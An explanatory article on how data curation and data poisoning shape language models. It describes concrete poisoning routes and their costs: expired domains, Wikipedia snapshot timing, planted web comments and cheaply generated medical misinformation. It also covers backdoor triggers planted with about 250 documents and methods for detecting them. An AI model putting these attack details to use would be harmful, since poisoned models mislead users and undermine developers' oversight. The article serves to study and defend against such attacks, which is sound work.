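# How Poisoned and Curated Training Data Change What AI Models Learn

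## How a language model learns from its training data

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given the opening of a document, it computes a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Chat assistants and coding agents work by making many such predictions in sequence. The program's knowledge comes from training rather than from people writing it in by hand. Training repeatedly adjusts the program until its predictions fit a very large collection of text. Adding text to that collection, removing text from it, or giving part of it more weight changes the resulting model.

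Developers can shape what a model learns by choosing text that should make it better or safer, which is called data curation. Outsiders or disloyal insiders may also slip in text meant to change the model against the developer's wishes, which is called data poisoning. Researchers studying both look at how much data it takes to change a model, how far the change spreads beyond the text that caused it, and which abilities the data and the network's design make possible.

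### Predicting the next token

Before training, a program called a tokenizer cuts all text into tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. The model is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations whose result depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of parameters in current models at anywhere from millions to over a trillion. The parameters start with random values, so the model's predictions are random at first.

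Training takes a passage from the collection and compares the model's probabilities, at each position, with the token that really follows. The penalty at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. A probability of 0.5 costs about 0.69, a probability of 0.01 costs about 4.6, and complete confidence in the right token costs nothing. Added up over a passage, the penalties make the loss:

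L(θ) = − Σ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; θ)

Here uᵢ is the token at position i, the k tokens before it are the context, and θ stands for all the parameters together. Calculus then gives the gradient, which records for every parameter how the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. A gradient step moves all of them a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. Each step uses a new batch of passages, and a large training run processes trillions of tokens this way.

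The text supplies both the input and the correct output at every position, so developers can train on raw documents that no one has labelled. For the same reason, the procedure doesn't check whether a passage is true, useful or honest, and a false sentence changes the parameters by the same rule as a true one.

### The loss as a weighted sum

Training collections combine many sources: web pages, code, scientific papers, encyclopaedias. Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, describe such a mixture by giving each source i a weight hᵢ, with all the weights adding up to one, and drawing each training sample from source i with probability hᵢ. The loss that training tries to minimise is then

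L(θ) = h₁L₁(θ) + h₂L₂(θ) + … + hₖLₖ(θ)

where Lᵢ is the average loss on source i. Real training code works much like the formula. In the run that Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) describe in *OPEN-1B*, a random number generator picks the source of each next document, with probabilities that follow from the weights. Developers can keep the weights fixed or, as the survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) sets out, change them as training goes on.

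A small example shows what the weights do. Suppose that a collection has two sources, an encyclopaedia and a forum, and that the words "The capital of Australia is" turn up equally often in each. The encyclopaedia always continues with "Canberra" and the forum always with "Sydney". Let p be the probability that the model gives to "Canberra", with the rest going to "Sydney", and let h be the encyclopaedia's weight. The loss at this position is

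−h log p − (1 − h) log(1 − p)

and it is lowest when p equals h. With a weight of 0.9 on the encyclopaedia, training pushes the model towards "Canberra" nine times in ten. Equal weights push it towards a coin toss. Take the forum out altogether and the best value of p is 1.

Now suppose every forum page opens with a banner that the encyclopaedia lacks. The model can lower its loss further, to almost zero on both sources, by predicting "Sydney" after the banner and "Canberra" everywhere else.

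Real networks have limited capacity, so a model may learn nothing from a source that makes up a small share of its training data. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text, then tested the trained models on birth dates, employers and similar facts. Models with 410 million parameters recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 30% of the mixture or less, but about 80% of the facts when the share was 40%. More training barely helped. At a share of 20%, a 70-million-parameter model still scored near zero after seeing each biography some 3,000 times. Gu and colleagues argue that a network with limited capacity stores whatever reduces the total loss most, so it learns a source only when that source's share exceeds a threshold, which is lower for larger models.

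A source's weight also does two jobs at once, because it sets how much of the source the model trains on and how strongly errors on that source move the parameters. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Data Schedule*, separated the two by writing the update as

Δθ = −η Σ mᵢwᵢgᵢ

where mᵢ is the source's share of the batch, gᵢ its gradient and wᵢ a multiplier that the developer can turn without touching the data. They trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens, seven parts general knowledge to one part mathematics. Doubling the multiplier on mathematics raised the score on GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems, from 27.67 to 38.59 with no extra mathematical text. The score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, went from 31.40 to 32.27, a gain small enough that another run might not repeat it.

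The order of the data had a still larger effect. Li and colleagues trained a model on the same tokens in two blocks. Its final GSM8K score was 36.62 when the mathematics block came last but 0.76 when it came first, because training on the second block erased nearly everything the model had learned from the first. A description of a model's training data is therefore incomplete without the order.

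### How much text, and what else counts

Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, studied how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more text. They trained over 400 models and found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, so a model twice as large should be trained on twice as many tokens. They tested this with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher using the same amount of computation and four times as much data.

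The reasoning behind the rule is short. Let N be the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The loss follows, to a good approximation,

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where E is a floor that no amount of scale removes and the other letters are constants fitted to experiments. Computation is roughly proportional to N × D. Holding that product fixed and looking for the lowest loss gives αA/N^α = βB/D^β. The fitted exponents turn out nearly equal, and in that case D/N = (B/A)^(1/α), a ratio that does not depend on the budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) works through this derivation and notes that with α near 0.35, a B about 2.85 times as large as A gives the familiar figure of 20 tokens per parameter. Training at about that ratio is called compute-optimal, or Chinchilla-optimal.

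Commercial developers train well past the compute-optimal amount. The compute-optimal rule minimises only the compute used in training, and a smaller model trained for longer takes less compute to run afterwards. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) puts recent production systems at hundreds to thousands of tokens per parameter. The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI reports in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) that it used 45 trillion tokens to train a model with 552 billion parameters in its main network. That is about 80 tokens per parameter, or about 2,800 counting only the 16 billion parameters that are active for each token the model writes. Many controlled experiments on poisoning and filtering stop at the compute-optimal amount or not far beyond it, so applying their results to the models people use requires extrapolation.

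A model's abilities depend on more than its size and the amount of text it is trained on. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the test scores of 92 open models with 11 million to 110 billion parameters. Their predictions improved by 3 to 28% when they considered the composition of the data and the design of the network as well as model size and token count. This evidence is correlational because the models differ in many ways at once, but it suggests that data composition and network design also affect what a model can do.

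What a language model learns depends on the content of its training text and on its inductive bias, which is everything apart from the data that makes a learner prefer one solution over another that fits the data equally well. Inductive bias includes the network's architecture, its starting parameters and the update rule. An emergent capability is an ability that is absent in smaller or less trained models and appears, often abruptly, in larger or longer-trained ones.

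### Three stages of training

Training a modern model involves several stages, each using different data that different people can access. The stages described in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) can serve as the example, because the Allen Institute for AI published all of its data for this family of models, which have 7 and 32 billion parameters.

Pretraining is the first stage and by far the largest. For Olmo 3, it covered up to 5.9 trillion tokens. About 76% came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, 13.6% from academic PDFs and 6.9% from code on GitHub. Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks supplied 0.04%. Much of this material comes from sites where the public can post pages, papers or code. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) singles out pretraining as a concern for that reason.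 No developer can read billions of documents, so software does nearly all the checking.

Midtraining comes next, a shorter stage on better or more specialised text. The term is recent and has no standard definition, as *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes. In *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025), Tu, Zhang and colleagues list its usual purposes as improving mathematics, coding, reasoning and the handling of long documents. Olmo 3 used 100 billion tokens in this stage, followed by another 50 to 100 billion to teach the models to work with long inputs. Well over half of the 100 billion were synthetic, meaning that other language models had written or rewritten them. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini turned Reddit threads into multiple-choice questions, and Alibaba's Qwen3 rewrote web pages about mathematics. The content of such text depends on whoever posted the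 original, the company that trained the rewriting model, and the developer who wrote its instructions.

The result so far is a base model, which continues documents but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant or an agent. Developers first fine-tune the model on examples of good answers, then train it on pairs of answers in which one is better than the other. Finally, they use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes the attempts that score well more likely. Some of the examples come from logs of real conversations. Others come from contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, though Souly and colleagues note that there is less research on how practical this would be.

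A growing share of training data comes from models. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek-AI trained separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to reproduce their outputs. V4's successor kept the same post-training methods. According to DeepSeek-AI, every substantive change was in the data, mainly in automated systems that invent tasks and build the environments for them. Whoever controls the tasks and their scoring decides what the model is taught in post-training.

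### Curation and poisoning side by side

Curation consists of a few operations, each of which corresponds to a change in the weighted sum. Filtering sets the weight of some text to zero. The Olmo 3 team used simple rules to cut 252.6 billion web documents to 38.8 billion, removing spam, adult sites, text in other languages and pages full of symbols. Some developers also filter by subject, removing material on dangerous topics such as biological weapons.

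Deduplication removes copies. A page that occurs a hundred times in the collection counts a hundred times in the loss, so copies accidentally give it extra weight. For Olmo 3, deduplication cut the number of web documents from 38.7 billion to 9.7 billion.

Reweighting means deliberately choosing how much of the training data comes from each source. Ettinger and colleagues trained many small models, each with 30 million parameters, on different mixtures of sources. They then fitted a formula that predicts test results from each source's share and picked the mixture with the best predicted results. That mixture heavily favoured science and software. The method relies on small models being a good guide to large ones. The thresholds that Gu and colleagues found give a reason to doubt this, because a source that is useless to a small model may be valuable to a larger one.

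After removing accidental copies, the Olmo 3 team deliberately repeated some of the data, including up to seven copies of the highest-rated web pages. It also expanded 137 billion tokens of code to 409 billion. The last operation, adding synthetic text, adds a new term to the sum. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used both filtering and synthetic text to study how writing about AI affects a model's conduct. For one model, they filtered out documents that discuss AI, about 9% of the pretraining data. For two others, they added synthetic documents, roughly 1% of the total, that showed AI systems behaving well for one model and badly for the other.

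Poisoning uses the same means, but here an attacker inserts training examples to change the model against its developer's wishes. The change may affect everything the model does, or it may be a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when a particular feature, called the trigger, is present in the input. In the forum example, the banner is the trigger. The model gives the right capital without it, so a tester who never includes the banner will find nothing wrong. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters with only 250 documents.

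Gradient descent works the same way on poisoned and curated data. Tice and colleagues added documents about badly behaved AI to their own model's training data as part of a controlled experiment. If an outsider had secretly added the same documents to the same collection, the parameters would have changed in exactly the same way, but this would have been called poisoning. The practices differ in who chose the data and why. Findings about one therefore bear on the other, so a developer who learns how little synthetic text is needed to improve a model also learns something about the amount that might damage it.

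People outside the company usually cannot tell which has happened. Donaghy and colleagues sort models by how much their makers disclose. Closed models are available only through their maker's service. Open-weight models come with their parameters and varying, often partial, information about the data. Open-source models also come with the data and the training recipe. But computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware and the order of the sums, so even a second run of the same recipe ends with slightly different parameters. Unless the training can be reproduced exactly, outsiders cannot use a published recipe to rule out undisclosed text. Donaghy and colleagues built their own model so that anyone can replay a training step and get the identical result, bit for bit.

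## How planted text reaches training sets

A developer who trains on web text depends on pages that other people own and can change. Anyone can publish a page, and many sites let visitors add text. Domain names are leased, so anyone may take one over once its owner stops paying. Most early research on poisoning assumed that an attacker could get examples into a training set and studied what happened next. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider could do this and described two methods that were possible at the time.

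### Lapsed domains and frozen snapshots

The first route was through collections of captioned images. These are too large and too legally awkward to distribute as files, so the maintainer publishes a list of web addresses with a caption for each, and every user downloads the images themselves, sometimes years later. If a domain has expired by then, anyone who has bought it can choose what the user downloads from it.

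Carlini and colleagues found that 0.71% of the roughly 400 million images in LAION-400M were on expired domains. An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the collection for less than $60 a year. Older collections had a larger share of images on expired domains. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that anyone could buy for under $1,000.

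Altering even less than 0.01% of a dataset can affect the model trained on it. In a private copy of LAION-400M, the team replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained an image-recognition model on the result. In 60% of trials, the model gave a chosen picture the wrong label they had picked for it. The team also bought a few lapsed domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests without serving any images. Over six months, they counted more than 800 dataset downloads that an attacker could have tampered with. They looked for signs of earlier tampering and found only a domain reseller whose server returned advertisements instead of pictures.

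The second route was Wikipedia. Its editors revert most vandalism within minutes, but developers train on snapshots of the site, which Wikipedia took twice a month in a predictable order. A false edit made shortly before a snapshot stays in that copy even after editors revert it on the site. Carlini and colleagues estimated from 18 months of edit history, without making any edits themselves, that an attacker could have altered 6.5% of English articles. They expected bans and limits on rapid editing to keep the actual figure well below that. Most of the other languages they checked were easier targets than English.

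The maintainers of six image datasets responded by publishing a cryptographic hash for each picture. A hash is a short code computed from the file, and it no longer matches if the file changes. The most popular download tool added an option to check the hashes. Carlini and colleagues also advised Wikipedia to randomise the order of its snapshots, or to delay each one while moderators caught up. Three large datasets released after their warning still lacked hashes.

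### Comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in the collection behind Olmo 3, and nearly all the rest comes from Common Crawl. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied a route into that much larger part, the comment sections of ordinary websites. They estimated the chance that a comment aimed at a random crawled page ends up in the training data as a product of three probabilities:

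P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

In a sample of 181,857 pages, 3.4% had comments. When the team replaced real comments with its own text in saved copies of those pages, 71.9% of that text survived the conversion from web page to plain text. The Olmo 3 filters for form, language and quality then let through 5.5% of the pages. Together, these rates imply that planted text would reach the collection from about 0.13% of pages, or roughly 1 in 750. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents. Getting that many into the collection at this rate would take attempts on about 190,000 pages, which automated posting could manage. The 0.13% estimate may be too high, because the team never posted on live sites, where spam protection would stop some comments, and other developers' filters may be stricter. Advertisements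 hardly ever get in, because the text that the crawler saves doesn't include their content.

Graf and colleagues also tested whether such comments change a model. They trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on web text mixed with comments that favoured one company over a rival. When the comments supplied 0.1% of the tokens, the largest base model preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of test pairs, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After ordinary fine-tuning on chat and safety examples, the rates were 54.0% and 51.3%, so most of the planted preference had disappeared.

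Even the lowest dose tested, 0.001%, shifted the largest base model by 11 points. That dose is still about half a million tokens, or roughly ten thousand comments of the length used in the study. At odds of 1 in 750, an attacker would have to try more than seven million pages to plant that many. Swaying a model's general preferences this way therefore looks much harder than planting a backdoor.

### False medical articles

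Alber and colleagues at New York University tested how small amounts of false medical text in training data affect a model. Their paper, *Medical Large Language Models Are Vulnerable to Data-Poisoning Attacks*, was published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. They used the Pile, a public collection of training text. According to TechSpot, they picked 60 topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, had GPT-3.5 write false articles about them, and replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant material with these articles. Models trained on the altered collections repeated more falsehoods about the targeted topics and also produced more harmful text on medical subjects that the team had not targeted.

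The team then lowered the dose to as little as one million tokens out of 100 billion, or 0.001%. Those tokens came from 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation that cost $5 to generate. The researchers measured harm by comparing how much harmful medical content a model wrote with how much a model trained on clean data wrote. They put the increase at 4.8%, in a passage Tangermann quotes in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*.

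This last result is statistically weak. Carew, who reviewed the work for physicians, gives a P value of 0.038, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 4 times in 100 if the poison had no effect. Carew also points out that the experiments used a single training dataset. The researchers calculated that the same attack on a model trained on 2 trillion tokens would need 40,000 articles and cost under $100. That calculation assumes that poisoned text must make up a fixed share of the data, an assumption that Souly and colleagues' backdoor experiments call into question.

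The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on five standard medical benchmarks. Such benchmarks mostly use multiple-choice questions, and a model can pick the right option but still write falsehoods in free-form answers. They also cover all of medicine, so few questions, if any, concern the poisoned topic. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a guide for health systems, concludes from this case that benchmark scores cannot be the main signal that a model is safe.

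Since neither careful prompting nor instruction tuning removed the effect, Alber and colleagues proposed checking the model's answers. Their program picks out medical phrases and looks them up in a knowledge graph, a database of accepted relations between diseases, drugs and treatments. According to NYU Langone, the researchers' own hospital, the program caught 91.9% of the malicious content in a simulation. They also report an F1 score of 85.7%, a measure that reflects both missed content and false alarms. Together, the two figures imply that about one alarm in five was false. The check leaves the model poisoned and works only on statements that the database covers.

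### Propaganda in training data or in search results

Outside the laboratory, the best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. The network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. The American Sunlight Project, a US research group, argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the network may exist to get chatbots to repeat its stories, and named the tactic "LLM grooming".

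In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from a Moscow-based "news" network 33% of the time (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*). Sadeghi and Blachez wrote of the chatbots' "retrieved data". Most chatbots can search the web while composing an answer, and a page found this way affects that answer without changing the model's parameters. Many readers nonetheless took the result as proof of poisoned training data, and the Alliance for Securing Democracy described it that way.

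Alyukov and colleagues ran a second audit, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, in April 2025. They repeatedly put 13 questions to four chatbots from two countries and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported the false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually with a warning that the story was unverified or disputed. The researchers criticised NewsGuard for withholding its full list of questions, for using obscure questions designed to get round safety filters, and for counting answers that mentioned a false claim only to flag it.

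All 34 citations of Pravda sites appeared in answers to narrow questions on which reliable outlets had published little. Alyukov and colleagues call such gaps "data voids" and attribute the citations to them rather than to manipulation. Both explanations can be true, because a network that publishes millions of pages will fill many gaps, and Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that someone may create a void on purpose. The audit's thirteen questions are also too few to show how often ordinary users encounter this material.

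Neither audit can show whether chatbots picked up planted text in training or through search, because both used chatbots with search available. How quickly the text reappears sometimes indicates which it was. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, Schneier recounts how a journalist posted an invented ranking of hot-dog-eating reporters and saw leading chatbots repeat it within 24 hours. That is far too soon for a new training run, so despite Schneier's title, the chatbots had almost certainly found the page by searching.

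Another way is to test a base model without search. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, by giving it the opening sentence of a known article and letting it continue. The model reproduced almost word for word a January 2023 article from the Russian state outlet RT about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. The model could not reproduce anything from another Russian operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of that operation's pages.

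State propaganda has therefore entered the training data of at least one major model. It is not yet known whether the Pravda network's pages have too. Common Crawl held 37 of the network's English pages in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later, but the Llama model's training data ends in December 2023. DFRLab expects the newer pages to skew future models. Its test cannot show that, because a model that can recite an article from its first line will not necessarily repeat the article's claims when asked about the subject.

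The operator of a search tool can block a domain the same day, but correcting what a model has already learned from planted text requires further training or a new model.

### Poisoning as protest

Some people poison training data openly, as a protest. In January 2024 Shawn Shan, Ben Zhao and colleagues at the University of Chicago released Nightshade, a free program for artists. It changes the pixels of a picture so slightly that people hardly notice, but an image generator trained on enough such pictures begins to produce one kind of object when asked for another. The team wanted to make training on artists' work without permission costly for companies. In the team's own tests, fewer than 100 altered pictures could spoil a popular generator's response to a single prompt.

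Poison Fountain, which began in January 2026, targets AI companies in general. Futurism describes it as an effort to feed their web crawlers text that damages the models trained on it. Its members reportedly include employees of large US AI companies, though this claim comes from a single source who spoke to the technology site The Register.

The effect of either campaign on commercial models is unknown. Developers do not publish what they collect or what their filters discard, and outsiders could not tell the effects of poisoned data from any other flaw in a model. Graf and colleagues offer indirect evidence about text. In their tests, having a language model rewrite pages before training, as the Olmo 3 team did, removed poison meant to make a model produce nonsense, but about two-thirds of planted factual claims survived. Plausible false claims may therefore be harder to remove than text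 meant to make a model malfunction.

### What screening can catch

Provenance records, which show where data came from and whether it has changed, give the strongest guarantee, but its scope is narrow. A matching hash proves that a file is the one the maintainer indexed, but the maintainer may have indexed a bad file. Rejecting every file whose hash doesn't match also discards a lot of usable data. Carlini and colleagues checked 3.3 million images from a 2018 collection and found 2.9 million still online, of which only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Most of the rest had undergone harmless changes such as resizing. Common Crawl has no trusted original to compare with. Labels that creators attach to their content might help, but Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* that such schemes need more coordination between institutions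 than yet exists.

Filters on incoming text look for bad writing, so well-written lies can pass through them. Graf and colleagues found no significant difference in survival between their planted comments and real ones. They suggest removing comments before training, or comparing successive copies of a page and treating newly added text with suspicion. Either method would also remove genuine discussion. Carlini and colleagues considered trusting only material that appears on many separate sites. This would make attacks harder, but the Pravda network already publishes the same stories on 150 sites.

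If poison gets through, an auditor can still examine the finished model. Data attribution, which tries to trace a behaviour back to particular training examples, is unreliable for some kinds of influence. Several methods published in 2026 try instead to recover an unknown trigger. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft describe a scanner for open-weight models that works without prior knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour it sets off, as AI News (2026) reports. Models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, so the scanner has the suspect model generate text freely, which may reveal fragments of the poison. It also looks for unusual patterns in how the network processes its input. Microsoft says false alarms are rare, according to The Hacker News (2026).

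The fragments do not always appear. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), researchers drew 512 samples from a model with a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one sample was related to Harry Potter, and it would not have triggered the backdoor. This tested only the sampling step, and the trigger was a manner of speaking rather than a fixed phrase.

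Other methods search for inputs that would make the model misbehave. *CSO-LLM* (2026) recovered triggers of one to three tokens from models of up to about 4 billion parameters, while rival methods succeeded only on some models and datasets. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (November 2026) examines the fine-tuned parameters with the help of the original base model, without running the suspect model. It often ranks one of the trigger's tokens first in a vocabulary of 49,152. The researchers also attacked their own method and found that an attacker who knows about it can hide the trigger during training without weakening the backdoor.

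That approach also assumes the auditor trusts the base model, so it doesn't help if the poison arrived during pretraining. No search for triggers will find false claims about vaccines that a model has learned, because those claims appear in its ordinary answers without any trigger.

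## How many poisoned documents it takes to plant a hidden trigger

Until late 2025, most researchers studying poisoned pretraining data measured an attack by the percentage of the data the attacker controlled. In 2024, for instance, Yiming Zhang and colleagues planted several kinds of backdoor by controlling 0.1% of the data. If success depends on this percentage, larger models are harder to poison. Under compute-optimal training, a model with twenty times as many parameters trains on twenty times as much text, so an attacker who needs 0.1% of that text has to write twenty times as many documents.

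Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested this assumption by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing the amount of clean text. The table shows how much it matters whether the assumption holds. It assumes each poisoned document is 1,680 tokens long, the average in their experiments.

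| Model size | Training tokens | Documents needed to reach 0.1% | Share that 250 documents make up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | about 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | about 24,000 | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | about 83,000 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | about 155,000 | 0.00016% |

For a commercial model trained on 45 trillion tokens, 0.1% would be about 27 million documents.

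### Seventy-two models trained from scratch

Souly and colleagues trained models of all four sizes on compute-optimal amounts of text, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through it. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the compute-optimal amount. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times with different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

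The planted behaviour was harmless. The model was meant to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. The team chose gibberish because a base model can already produce it, so they could track the backdoor throughout pretraining. Other behaviours, such as writing insecure code, usually show up reliably only after fine-tuning.

They measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token:

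perplexity = exp( −(1/T) Σ log P(uᵢ | earlier tokens) )

Here T is the number of tokens in the passage. A perplexity of 50 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. The team had each model continue 300 passages of ordinary text, once with the trigger added and once without, and compared the two perplexities. When the difference was above 50, the text was visibly degraded.

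The attack failed at every model size with 100 documents but worked at every size with 250, when the difference in perplexity was above 200 by the end of training. For the largest model, those 250 documents supplied 420,000 poisoned tokens (250 × 1,680) out of 260 billion, or 0.00016%. They made up a share about 22 times as large of the smallest model's training data, yet did not do more damage. Anthropic's graphs from the study show the 600-million-parameter model ending with a difference of about 240, and the two largest models with 400 to 500.

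The graphs also show when the backdoor formed. Perplexity after the trigger stayed low for a long stretch of training, then climbed steeply once the model had trained on roughly 100 to 200 poisoned documents. The smallest model needed 150 to 250. This explains why the runs with 100 poisoned documents failed, since they used up those documents at about the point where perplexity began to climb in the other runs.

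In the main comparison, model size and clean text grew together. More clean text might make the attack harder while a bigger model learns it from fewer examples, so the two effects could cancel and keep the number of poisoned documents needed constant. The runs with half and double the text help separate these effects. At a fixed model size, the attack began to work at roughly the same number of poisoned documents across a fourfold range of clean text. That range is narrow, but the team's smaller experiments covered a wider one.

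### Changing the mixture and the stage of training

Souly and colleagues tested a second behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger, on Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published intermediate checkpoints and the training code. They took the 6.9-billion-parameter version halfway through its pretraining and continued training it with poisoned text that taught it the switch. The model had to keep writing sensible text in another language, which is more demanding than producing broken output. They measured the attack success rate, the share of triggered test inputs on which the planted behaviour appears.

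Over 300 training steps, the team varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%. Runs with very different shares had similar attack success rates once they had trained on the same number of poisoned examples. Runs with a low share took longer to reach that number and trained on more clean text along the way. The team also poisoned three checkpoints from about a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway through, and near the end. At the same learning rate, all three learned the behaviour within four fully poisoned batches, so the amount of clean text a model had already trained on made little difference. One of these poisoned models scored within about one percentage point of the clean model on eight standard tests.

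The model needed more poisoned examples in total to reach the same attack success rate when they made up half of a batch rather than a tenth. A few hundred documents scattered through a web-sized collection would rarely share a batch, so this probably matters little for a real attack, but it is a clue to how models learn from poisoned data.

The fine-tuning experiments covered the widest range of clean data amounts. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples required. They found the same with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through the company's public service. In the German version of the test, the attack's success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo passed 80% somewhere between 50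 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

The number of poisoned examples needed is near-constant rather than constant, because in the fine-tuning results it rises slightly with the size of the dataset, n. In a formula fitted to those results, the number grows with log log n, which increases by only log 2 when n is squared. The team warns that many other formulas would fit about as well. Their best formula for the Pythia experiments did not contain n.

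### Why clean text may not dilute a trigger

The rule for gradient descent makes the result less surprising. Suppose a collection holds N documents, n of them poisoned, and each training step uses a batch of B documents. One pass through the collection takes N/B steps, and poisoned documents make up a fraction n/N of the average batch. With a learning rate η, and g as the gradient that a poisoned document contributes, the total push towards the planted behaviour is roughly

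η × (N/B) × (n/N) × g = ηng/B

Adding clean text to the training data makes the poison a smaller part of each training step, on average, but it also adds steps in the same proportion, so the model's total exposure to the poison stays the same. The clean text can then protect the model only if it counteracts the planted behaviour, as further clean training sometimes does.

When a trigger phrase is rare, the poisoned documents are nearly the only evidence of what follows it, and they all show the same pattern. The phrase works like the banner in the example of the encyclopaedia and the forum, where the two sources' shares stopped mattering once the banner marked the forum's pages.

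The sum is only approximate, because it treats g as fixed and ignores the way modern optimisers rescale each step. It does suggest that the learning rate should matter, and the experiments support this. When Souly and colleagues cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's learning rate to a sixteenth, the number of poisoned examples needed to pass 80% rose from 20 to 90. When they fine-tuned Llama with a learning rate that fell steadily to zero, poisoned examples placed at the end had almost no effect. The figure of 250 therefore applies only to one training set-up and one behaviour.

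The sum doesn't account for how poisoned examples are packed into batches, since it predicts that n examples have the same effect however they are spread. Souly and colleagues hypothesize that a model has to take a certain number of sequential gradient steps on poisoned data. Five hundred poisoned examples in one batch produce a single step, computed from the model as it was before that batch. Spread over many batches, they produce many steps, and each can build on earlier changes. If each poisoned document usually lands in its own batch, the number of documents roughly equals the number of steps. The team presents this explanation as a guess that needs further work.

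*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) gives a more formal account by exactly solving a very small model, a single artificial neuron trained on two clusters of points. It derives how strong a trigger, α, an attacker needs when a fraction π of the data is poisoned. If training only reweights existing features, α must grow in proportion to π^(−1/2). If training can build new features, such as a detector for the trigger itself, α grows only as π^(−1/4). With twenty times as much clean data, the trigger would have to be about 4.5 times as strong in the first case and 2.1 times in the second. Large networks do build new features, so the result points in the same direction as the experiments. But the required strength still depends on π, so the result explains only a weak effect of dilution, not the absence of one.

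### Larger models and sample efficiency

Larger models are generally more sample-efficient, meaning they learn as much from fewer examples. If that also holds for poisoned examples, larger models should be easier to backdoor. Researchers had looked for this effect before 2025.

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, added 100 poisoned examples to the fine-tuning data of models with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. The examples taught the models to classify negative text as positive when it contained a chosen phrase. The smallest model made this error about 40% of the time, and the other two nearly always did. A second experiment tried to degrade the models' output in general, and it affected the largest model least.

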